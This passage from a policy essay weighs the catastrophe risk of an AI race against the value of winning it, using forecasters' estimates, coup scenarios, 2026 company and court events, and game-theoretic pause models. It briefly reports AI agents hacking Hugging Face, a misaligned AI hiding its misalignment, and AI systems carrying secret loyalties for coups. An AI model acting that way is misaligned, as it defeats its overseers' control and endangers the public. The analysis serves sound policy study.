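In Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 15 points but lengthens the takeoff by only about five weeks. Domestic regulation adds another five months and lowers the risk by 5 more points. Plan A then adds four and a half years and lowers it by another 27 points.

Five weeks alone could hardly account for the 15-point difference. Under Plan C the leading company also makes a more serious effort, which presumably explains much of it. If effort explains most of the difference, a company could avoid most of the added danger by giving up a small part of its lead. For a side eight months ahead, losing five weeks lowers the chance of winning by about 3.5 points on the contest function used earlier. At a premium of 0.5 and a 60% risk under restraint, avoiding that loss would justify less than one point of added risk.

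The circumstances in which leaders would choose each plan may also explain part of the gap. A company that slows down voluntarily probably has careful managers, and it may have seen clear warning signs. Its systems might be safer than a reckless company's even if both worked at the same speed. Lifland's figures for attempted plans don't show how much of the difference would remain if the same managers, with the same evidence, went faster.

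The estimates are also less independent than they look. Three of them put the highest risk at 75%, but all three come from one small circle of forecasters. Greenblatt and Lifland wrote *AI 2040* together, and Lifland's group published the later 75% estimate. The group is arguing for a slowdown, so a judge should be as wary of its numbers as of a chip company's views on export controls. These forecasters also don't agree closely. For a slowdown with China, Greenblatt estimates 7%, Kokotajlo about 15% and Lifland 28%, though each has a somewhat different plan or outcome in mind. For domestic regulation, the group's example gives 40% and Lifland's table 55%, a 15-point difference over one policy that is as large as Lifland's gap between Plans C and D.

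Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a takeover. AI Futures Project says an early threshold might be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one might be the death of more than a billion people. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before the late threshold is reached, so a forecaster who uses the late one could count fewer takeovers by a given date.

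No outside body has produced better numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report based on information from several companies, but it contains no quantitative estimate of risk. The conditional estimates are therefore informed guesses. They are still more useful than a precise overall probability, because they at least address how much risk haste adds, which is what the judge needs to know.

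### Whether competition makes developers less careful

All these estimates assume that developers in a race would do less for safety. The models in the previous two sections usually predict this, and in 2026 the leading companies gave evidence both for and against it.

In February Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The change suggests that even a company founded to put safety first finds such a promise hard to keep when others are close behind. A more charitable explanation is that stopping might protect nobody if rivals carried on, as in Tan's model. On either explanation, Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends on its position in the race. A company that sees the danger is therefore more likely to keep going when the race is close.

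Competition does not always prevent a pause. Later in the year, between July and September, OpenAI paused some of its work on its most capable models and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic paused some of its work. Both were competing with each other and with Google, and Anthropic had weakened its pledge only months earlier. So a company's written commitments are an imperfect guide to what it will do.

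The pauses are weaker evidence about a race to superintelligence. Under the contest function, a company that is level with its rival lowers its chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points if it stops for two weeks, and by less if the rival stops too. OpenAI had also just had a very public failure, when its agents hacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo warns that the worst failures may be hidden, because a capable AI system that knows it is misaligned could conceal this until concealment no longer mattered. A company that reliably stops after visible accidents might therefore still fail to stop for hidden misalignment.

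The companies' other behaviour is also mixed evidence. According to AI Futures Project, many have chosen to start giving METR information about risks. But the group thinks they are unlikely to publish much more voluntarily, since it would not be in their competitive interest. It also reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. These employees would have had less reason to sign if they expected their employers to slow down unprompted.

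In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and it wants democratic governments to make them. This position is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI, which would rather not slow down alone.

The record of 2026 therefore suggests that competition weakens promises to stop, though companies still stop for a while when something goes visibly wrong. It does not show how many percentage points a race would add to the risk of catastrophe.

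### When speed might help safety

Some defenders of fast development argue that safety research needs the most capable models. Researchers can't study a dangerous behaviour before a system can show it, and a method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Capable systems can also do safety research themselves. On this view, a developer that stops too early spends its extra time studying the wrong models with worse tools.

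Many advocates of a slowdown accept much of this. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough to solve alignment if humans did all the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a vast number of trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. In the *AI 2040* scenario, AI development therefore continues until AI matches the best human experts, then pauses for several years.

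AI Futures Project reaches the same conclusion about domestic rules. Most of the delay from a fixed limit on computing power for AI research would come at low levels of capability. The group would rather have that delay late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can contribute more to alignment. Gan similarly assumes, in modeling an 18-month takeoff, that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

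An early pause could increase the danger, because if companies keep buying chips while they hold back from training stronger models, the takeoff will be faster once the pause ends. AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse. Some of its members think aggressive slowing would clearly help today, while others expect the effect to be neutral or only slightly good. They agree that it would help by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

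Long delays carry other risks. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe and powerful AI might help to prevent. If such dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year (an invented figure), a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point to the risk under restraint. Alexander thinks these dangers allow a delay of decades but not of centuries.

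These arguments support reaching a certain level of capability without undue delay. They give much less support to racing, because time spent with capable models is what helps safety, and a developer with a rival close behind may have to move on from them within weeks. A company could develop quickly now and slow down later, but it might not keep to that plan. AI Futures Project notes that a government could change its mind, or people might not agree that the dangerous stage had arrived until AI had passed it.

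The risk that haste adds depends on when the haste occurs. Lifland's 15-point figure is the difference in risk between two ways of going through a takeoff that begins around the end of the decade. It doesn't necessarily apply to whether companies should slow down this year, because haste now could add much less risk, or even reduce it.

### The estimates and the running example

In the running example, the tolerance for added risk is 7.7 points when the risk under restraint is 10%. Most of the estimates above put the risk under restraint much higher, which lowers the tolerance. The table shows the tolerance for each pair of estimates, with the premium still at 0.5 and the win chances at 60% and 75%.

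| Estimate | Risk under restraint | Risk under racing | Risk that racing adds | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Plan C against Plan D | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 3.4 points |
| Lifland, Plan C+ against Plan D | 55% | 75% | 20 points | 3.9 points |
| AI Futures Project, capped risk against full speed | 40% | 75% | 35 points | 5.1 points |
| Lifland, Plan A against Plan D | 28% | 75% | 47 points | 6.2 points |
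| Greenblatt, Plan A against Plan E | 7% | 75% | 68 points | 8.0 points |

Every estimate is at least four times the tolerance. Even in the first row, which is the most favourable to racing, the win chance would have to change far more than in the running example. If racing gave the preferred side a 75% chance of winning, it would be worthwhile only if restraint cut that chance to about 9% or less. With a premium of 1, restraint would have to cut it to 47% or less.

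A fall to 9% is hard to reconcile with the same forecasters' view of China. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, because much of China's progress relies on American work. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close.

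In the running example, someone who trusts these forecasters should therefore favour restraint, while someone who sides with Rosenberg's sceptics should favour racing. Most people will be somewhere in between, and they can ask how much they would need to trust the forecasters to favour restraint.

Suppose a judge thinks that either the forecasters are right or the risk is 5% whichever policy the preferred side chooses. With a premium of 0.5 and Lifland's figures for Plans C and D, restraint is the better choice if the judge gives the forecasters at least a 41% chance of being right. With the AI Futures Project's 40% and 75%, a 21% chance is enough, because restraint reduces the risk more. If the premium is 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 9% and 4%. A judge who cares only a little about who wins can therefore think these forecasters are probably wrong and still have good reason to favor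 restraint.

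## How racing changes the side it is meant to help

How much better it would be for the preferred side to win depends on what that side is like when the race ends, perhaps after years of hurry, secrecy and fear. People usually judge this from what the side is like today. Americans who want their country to win, for example, think of its elections, courts and free press. If racing damages those institutions, victory will be worth less than they assumed.

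### What a worse winner costs

In the running example, racing loses its whole benefit if it lowers the value of the preferred side's safe win from 1 to 0.9. If no catastrophe occurs, racing is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as restraint.

In general, the loss of value that cancels the benefit is:

cancelling loss = e(1 − p₀/p₁)

With a premium of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a loss of only 0.02 is enough.

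The loss may be easier to estimate as the chance that racing leaves the preferred side no better than its rival. In the example, a win by the preferred side would then be worth only 0.5, so a 20% chance of this happening lowers the average value of a win by 0.1. Racing's benefit disappears if the chance reaches 1 − p₀/p₁. This threshold doesn't depend on the premium, because detesting the rival more raises both the gain from victory and the loss if the preferred side comes to resemble it.

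| Chance that racing leaves the preferred side no better than its rival | Average value of its safe win | Break-even risk | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 17.7% | 7.7 points |
| 5% | 0.975 | 15.9% | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 0.95 | 14.0% | 4.0 points |
| 20% | 0.9 | 10.0% | None |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.7% | None |

A side with a good lead can tolerate less of this damage. If a side is eight months ahead and restraint would cut its lead to six, an 8% risk that racing makes it no better than its rival would cancel the benefit of racing. A side that could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 25% by racing could tolerate a 60% risk of becoming no better than its rival.

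Racing may also change the rival for the worse. If the value of a safe win by the rival fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and the value of one by the preferred side stayed at 1, racing could add up to 5.3 percentage points of catastrophe risk and still be worthwhile. If both values fell by 0.1, the break-even risk would be 7.1%, so racing would be worthwhile only if it made catastrophe less likely than restraint does.

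This calculation should include only the damage that racing causes. Advanced AI may give rulers dangerous power even if a country builds it slowly, so the initial estimate of the premium should already account for that danger.

### How rivalry could remake a country

*The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941) described where lasting military rivalry might lead. Lasswell, an American political scientist writing before his country entered the Second World War, imagined states in which "specialists on violence" had replaced businessmen as the most powerful group. Their leaders would judge every social change by what it added to fighting strength, choose their own successors, and recruit "much more for bias and obedience than for objectivity and originality". Legislatures would disappear or become ceremonial, though the rulers would still claim to speak for the people.

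Lasswell thought a garrison state probable enough to study, but not inevitable. He distinguished it from wartime emergency powers, which lack its permanence and public acceptance.

He expected such a state to need its people's goodwill, because modern production is easy to sabotage. Its rulers would therefore have to reduce large differences in income and make people feel part of a common effort. A government with AI to run its factories and drones to fight its wars would have much less need to do either.

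In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use this independence to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Leaders could replace them with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Someone inside a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty before the armed forces adopt them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

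A race would give people legitimate reasons to create the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. An army that fears falling behind may install AI before anyone has checked it for hidden loyalties, and fear of theft is a good reason to let very few people use the best model. No one has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on how AI might change the usual obstacles, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one would succeed.

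Katzke and Futerman argue that making superintelligence compatible with democracy would take time and public debate. People would want an AI system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason they want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles is a problem for political philosophy as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project would leave little room for that work. Only the part of their argument about haste and secrecy counts against racing, since the controllers of any superintelligence would have enormous power even if they had built it slowly.

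A race may also change who is in charge. A manager who promises results in one year looks more useful than one who asks for two, and colleagues who object may resign or lose influence. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Five years later the government revoked his security clearance. The board that heard his case counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, although the final decision rested on his character and associations.

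### One project or several

The USCC's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI might put American development in one organisation. In the basic race model, merging teams usually reduces the danger. A single project might also take fewer separate risks with untested systems.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it much less clear how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and give the United States more time to pause later. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own projects or try harder to steal American models. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

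A merger would more clearly concentrate power. When several companies compete, each employs people who could recognise and expose malpractice at another, and each has a reason to sell its best systems to the public. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and would probably work more closely with the government. Officials could compensate by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or by restricting its political lobbying. However, they could later repeal these rules more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

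Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but considers the answer very uncertain. *AI-Enabled Coups* comes from the same research group, so its warning is not independent. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development might make high safety standards harder to maintain.

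Suppose that in the running example, a race among several companies would carry a 17% risk of catastrophe, and merging them would lower it to 12% without changing the chance of winning. By the formula, the merger would be worthwhile if it added less than about a 13% chance of leaving the United States no better than its rival. Someone who thought the added chance was higher could therefore accept everything the race model implies about merging teams and still oppose the merger.

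### Secrecy in the first nuclear race

The Manhattan Project shows how much oversight can weaken during a race. It cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project but dropped his inquiry at the request of the secretary of war. Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years by the time Truman received a full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

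Much of this secrecy came from fighting a world war, and the country restored some control over the programme soon afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the army to a civilian commission and created a congressional committee to oversee it.

But officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the programme injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In April 1947 an official at the new commission wrote that it should not release documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Neither concern involved the Soviet Union. Americans learned most of the details only in the 1990s, so anyone who judged their country's conduct in the race before then could not have counted this harm.

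### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A dispute over military AI is a more recent test. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic asked it to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The company said current models were too unreliable for such weapons and such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Both uses would also let a government rely less on people who might refuse its orders.

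Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. He made the formal determination four days later. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that the department had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

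The department had made two designations, each under a different law. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the majority's reasoning. The department cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break the model's terms of use. It feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the second law did not require hostile intent, although the dissenting judge thought it did.

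Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on its models face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

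Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, so a company that can veto lawful military operations has unaccountable power of its own. This supports the department's position on democratic grounds, but the department could have solved the problem by buying from someone else. By May it had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Punishing Anthropic for its public statements, as the California judge found the department had done, goes much further than changing suppliers.

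It is not clear that racing caused the dispute, which was mainly about who controls the military's use of AI. The former officials argued that the designation could hurt the United States in its competition with China by depriving the government of useful models. The effect on other developers is also uncertain. They have seen that the government may punish a refusal, but Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the government's actions. The case is therefore better evidence that a government may punish a developer for setting limits than that racing causes the punishment. It also shows that American courts can still rule against the government in a dispute over national security.

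### OpenAI's changing commitments

A company can change as much as a government. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in its 2018 charter it warned of a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money and capped investors' returns. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to work on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In January 2024 it removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies. In October 2025 it replaced the for-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, which has no cap on returns. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the new corporation.

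Some controls survived, partly because of outside pressure. OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit to give up control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

These changes had other possible causes besides competition. OpenAI's leaders had discussed becoming a for-profit business as early as 2017, and some people stood to make a lot of money. But staying at the frontier cost billions of dollars, which a nonprofit funded by donations could hardly raise. Anthropic later weakened its commitments too, by dropping its pledge to pause. Someone who supported OpenAI in 2015 because it seemed a safer winner than Google was supporting an organisation with no investors to repay, but by 2025 its structure was very different.

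### Powers given up and reforms gained

The United States competed with the Soviet Union for more than 40 years without becoming a garrison state. In his 2000 history *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, Friedberg credits Americans' distrust of state power, which shaped both their institutions and their politicians' views. A review in the Claremont Review of Books adds that limits on the state helped the country preserve its economic vitality and outlast its rival. If that is right, a country doesn't have to become more like its rival to beat it.

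American governments have also given up emergency powers. After the Second World War they closed the censorship office, ended most price controls, and cut the armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

Rivalry also encouraged some reforms. In Brown v. Board of Education, the case that ended legal school segregation, the Justice Department argued that racial discrimination helped Communist propaganda. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress funded student loans and better science teaching. If competition with China had similar effects and raised the value of a safe American win from 1 to 1.05, racing in the running example could add up to 11.1 points of risk, rather than 7.7, before it did more harm than good. But the Cold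 War also led the State Department to revoke the passport of the singer and civil rights campaigner Paul Robeson, so its effects on civil rights were mixed.

These cases offer less reassurance about AI. Congress and the courts corrected some Cold War abuses only after many years. The FBI, for example, secretly disrupted political groups from 1956 to 1971, and Congress did not require court orders for most domestic national security wiretaps until 1978. A short AI race might leave no time for such corrections. Governments also needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers throughout the Cold War, and advanced AI could reduce that dependence. Friedberg's explanation is reassuring only to the extent that Americans still distrust state power as they did then.

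A country can also change in ways that Lasswell did not describe. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) argues that foreign policy can undermine a democratic republic without militarising it. Someone who looked only for soldiers in government would miss a small group of executives and officials who controlled the best AI.

### How to watch for the change

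Such changes usually come in small steps, and people who favour a side can find an excuse for each one. Someone comparing the sides can make such excuses harder by writing down in advance what would lower their estimate of the side they prefer. The best signs to list are events that outsiders can check and that affect whether anyone could still stop the people in charge.

To judge whether racing is changing the preferred side, an observer could check whether emergency measures have end dates and actually expire, and whether legislators and independent inspectors can examine the most capable systems, including unreleased ones. The observer could also track what happens to people who object, since a project that loses its cautious staff may change before its written policies do. In military systems, the observer could check whether a person can still refuse an order.

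If the full appeals court sided with Anthropic, that would be some evidence that the courts remain independent. A ruling against the company would not necessarily show the opposite, because it could come from an honest reading of the law. If the government lost and ignored the ruling, that would be more informative and much more alarming.

Secrecy makes these changes harder to see. If legislators stop receiving briefings or companies stop publishing evaluations, the judge should not treat the lack of bad news as evidence that the preferred side has not become worse. In the running example, a judge whose estimate of the chance that the preferred side becomes no better than its rival rises from 5% to 10% should accept at most 4.0 percentage points of added risk from racing, down from 5.9.

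Waiting for clear signs of damage is risky, because by the time they appear, the people who could have stopped the race may have lost the power to do so. Anyone deciding whether to race therefore has to take some of the expected damage into account.

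## What racing should be compared with

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on what the preferred side would do otherwise. The running example has mostly compared racing with slowing down unilaterally. The preferred side could also stop altogether, race now and slow down near the end, slow down only if its rival does, or make an agreement that both sides can verify.

The table gives the break-even risk of racing compared with each alternative, with the premium still at 0.5. The win chances and risks are invented, and each row assumes that the alternative works as intended. In the last two rows, racing gives only a 60% chance of winning, because a rival that would have held back under a deal races too.

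| Alternative | Its win chance | Its catastrophe risk | Win chance from racing instead | Break-even risk of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone for good | 0% | 10% | 75% | 48.6% |
| Slowing down alone | 60% | 10% | 75% | 17.7% |
| Racing first, then spending the gain on safety | 60% | 5% | 75% | 13.1% |
| Slowing down together | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10.0% |
| Verified agreement | 50% | 5% | 60% | 10.9% |

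If racing carries a 15% risk, it is better than stopping or slowing down unilaterally and worse than everything else in the table. Advocates can therefore make racing look good by comparing it with a unilateral stop, or bad by comparing it with a treaty that nobody will sign. A fair comparison uses the best available alternative and allows for the chance that it fails.

### Stopping alone

A side that stops permanently lets its rival win, and the remaining danger depends entirely on how careful that rival is. Opponents of a moratorium are often thinking of this case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues quote a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would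 "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it does not apply to a moratorium that China also observes.

A temporary stop reduces the leader's chance of winning by less. Under the contest function used earlier, a side that is 6.6 months ahead still has a 52% chance of winning after stopping for six months, and a 29% chance after stopping for a year. The reduction is even smaller if the rival depends on the leader's work, as Kokotajlo says China does in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

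The danger is that the rival catches up before the safety work is finished. The preferred side would then have used up its lead and still be in a close race.

### Racing first and spending the lead later

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a long lead and use part of it for alignment work when the danger is greatest. Plan C in *AI 2040* is similar, except that a leading company makes the decision.

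If the preferred side sprints, gains 4.2 months and then spends them all on safety, its chance of winning falls from 75% back to 60%, the same as if it had slowed down from the start. Sprinting first is therefore better than slowing down from the start only if a month of safety work does more good late than early. That may well be true, given the earlier arguments that safety research needs capable models.

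The American lead in released models is probably six to eight months, which may be too short to cover the pauses developers would need. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. He expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks the delays would probably add up to more than a year.

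Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and preventing distillation, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead that long might be enough for Kokotajlo's delays, but it would come from slowing China rather than from speeding up American development. China might also be less willing to discuss safety with a country that was trying to keep it permanently behind.

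Even a long lead does nothing for safety unless the leader uses it to pause. Suppose sprinting carries a 25% risk of catastrophe if the leader doesn't pause at the end. For a leader who has already sprinted, giving up the 4.2 months is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 18%. But sprinting and then pausing is better than slowing down from the start only if the risk falls below 10%. If the pause would cut the risk to 5%, planning to sprint and then pause is better only if the leader is at least 61% likely to actually pause.

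That chance may be hard to reach. The people in charge at the end of the sprint will hear the same argument that justified starting it, that the rival is close and second place is unacceptable. They may also have new evidence that their system works and no evidence of the hidden failures the pause was meant to find. A law requiring a pause at a stated level of capability would make the plan more credible, though a government that feared losing could repeal it.

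### Slowing down if the rival does

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

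An AI race could be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

The running example can become either, depending on how much danger racing adds. In the table, a side gains 4.2 months if it races while the other holds back.

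| What the two sides do | Preferred side's win chance | Risk and value in a prisoner's dilemma | Risk and value in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60% | 10%, worth 0.72 | 10%, worth 0.72 |
| Only the preferred side races | 75% | 15%, worth 0.74 | 22%, worth 0.68 |
| Both race | 60% | 20%, worth 0.64 | 28%, worth 0.58 |
| Only the rival races | 43% | 15%, worth 0.61 | 22%, worth 0.56 |

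With the lower risks, the preferred side gains by racing whether or not the rival races, since 0.74 is more than 0.72 and 0.64 is more than 0.61. With the higher risks, it should race only if the rival does. The same is true for the rival if its premium is also 0.5.

Reassurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side will race even if it is certain that the other will hold back. In the trust dilemma, reassurance can be enough to make both sides hold back. The preferred side should do so if it is at least 35% confident that the rival will, while the rival, which is behind and has less to lose, needs to be 51% confident. Abraham and colleagues at RAND named their report after the prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma. They disagree largely about how dangerous racing is, but each government's choice depends on how dangerous it believes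 racing to be.

A side can also escape a prisoner's dilemma if it can see what its rival does and respond. Suppose the preferred side offers to hold back for as long as the rival does, and the rival would certainly race if the preferred side raced. If the rival cheats, the preferred side finds out a month later and starts racing, with its lead one month shorter. With the lower risks in the table, the offer is worth making if the rival is at least 17% likely to hold back too. If detecting cheating would take four months, that likelihood must be at least 45%. A conditional slowdown therefore depends more on how quickly each side can detect cheating than on goodwill.

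### Four situations between two states

Roussel and colleagues try to work out when a moratorium would be in both states' interest. In their model, pausing removes all risk, and a state that wins by racing runs the 15% risk mentioned earlier. The outcome depends on four variables: the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and technological uncertainty. The winner's advantage and the cost of losing control together determine the premium, as shown earlier. There are four possible situations:

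- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

Suppose two states are exactly level and uncertainty is at the lower of the two values that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if their premium is above 0.39 and both pause if it is below 0.10. Between those values, they are in the trust situation. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the trust situation disappears. Both then race above 0.43 and pause below 0.22. In between, the leader pauses while the laggard races, so a lead can make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race.

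The running example's premium of 0.5 leads to a race in both cases. But if uncertainty doubles, level states are in the trust situation at any premium between 0.32 and 0.57, so the same two governments might be able to agree. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formula it works like luck, because more of it makes a state less sure that racing would bring victory.

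The model's 15% is a weak point. It comes from surveys in which the median forecast of extinction was often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Like other overall estimates, these survey figures don't measure how much danger racing adds. The model also uses the 15% to determine how much speed a state gains by racing, so a more dangerous race is always faster in the model.

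Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it on returning to office, and his recent remarks are evidence against their view. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the letters and wants the moratorium.

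### When developers would keep pace with safety

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a hazard, h, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping the more capable firm level with safety knowledge.

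A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. When both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. When both pace themselves, they grow at g(α − β). If the hazard is constant, racing together is better for both firms when:

h < (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this level, even firms that trusted each other completely would not stay at the safe pace. A firm whose rival races regardless faces a different choice, because its rival's progress will hurt it either way. It gives up (1 − g)α of growth by slowing down, so it does so only when:

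h > (1 − g)α

Above this level, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not. Between the two levels, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, only racing is possible if the hazard is below 0.5, only pacing if it is above 1, and both if it is in between. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In that range, both firms may prefer the safe pace and still end up racing.

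Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds and so favours pacing, whereas in some of the models described earlier, better safety encouraged contenders to take more risk. But if safety is already far behind, the leading firm races even when the pacing strategy is an equilibrium, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement that would have worked early on may therefore fail if it is made later.

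The firms care only about their own profits, as in Han's model, so the result for a low hazard doesn't show that the risk is worth taking. If they also cared about the people a disaster would harm, they would pace themselves even at lower hazards.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, the rival can cheat, build up a lead before the firm reacts, and keep that lead in the race that follows. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the firms tolerate a lag about seven times as long, because cheating becomes more dangerous for the firm that cheats. When progress is visible, a high enough hazard rules out racing. With a lag, a high enough hazard makes pacing sustainable however long the lag is, but racing remains possible too.

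### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a firm that stops can never restart. In their model, the danger comes only from developing more advanced AI, so it ends once both firms have stopped. The firms keep profiting from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite date. A firm that stops no longer threatens to overtake its rival, so the rival can safely stop too. But competition delays that date. In one example, the firms may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, compared with 0.3 if profits did not depend on who was ahead.

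When news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news removes that equilibrium, but each firm would still like the other to stop first.

The firms may also suspect that a rival is a fanatic who would never stop. If they trust each other too little, they always race to disaster, and at intermediate levels of trust they may either stop at once or never stop. Better monitoring can initially make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation than risk stopping first.

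The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were temporary. A company risks less by pausing if it can resume later, but its rivals then have less reason to pause too, since they know it may resume. Destroying chips or closing factories would be closer to the irreversible stop in the model, but it would be much harder to get anyone to agree to it.

### The agreement proposed in AI 2040

A verified agreement is meant to solve both problems by making cheating visible and giving each side reason to believe that the other is holding back. The most detailed proposal is Plan A in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its creators think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

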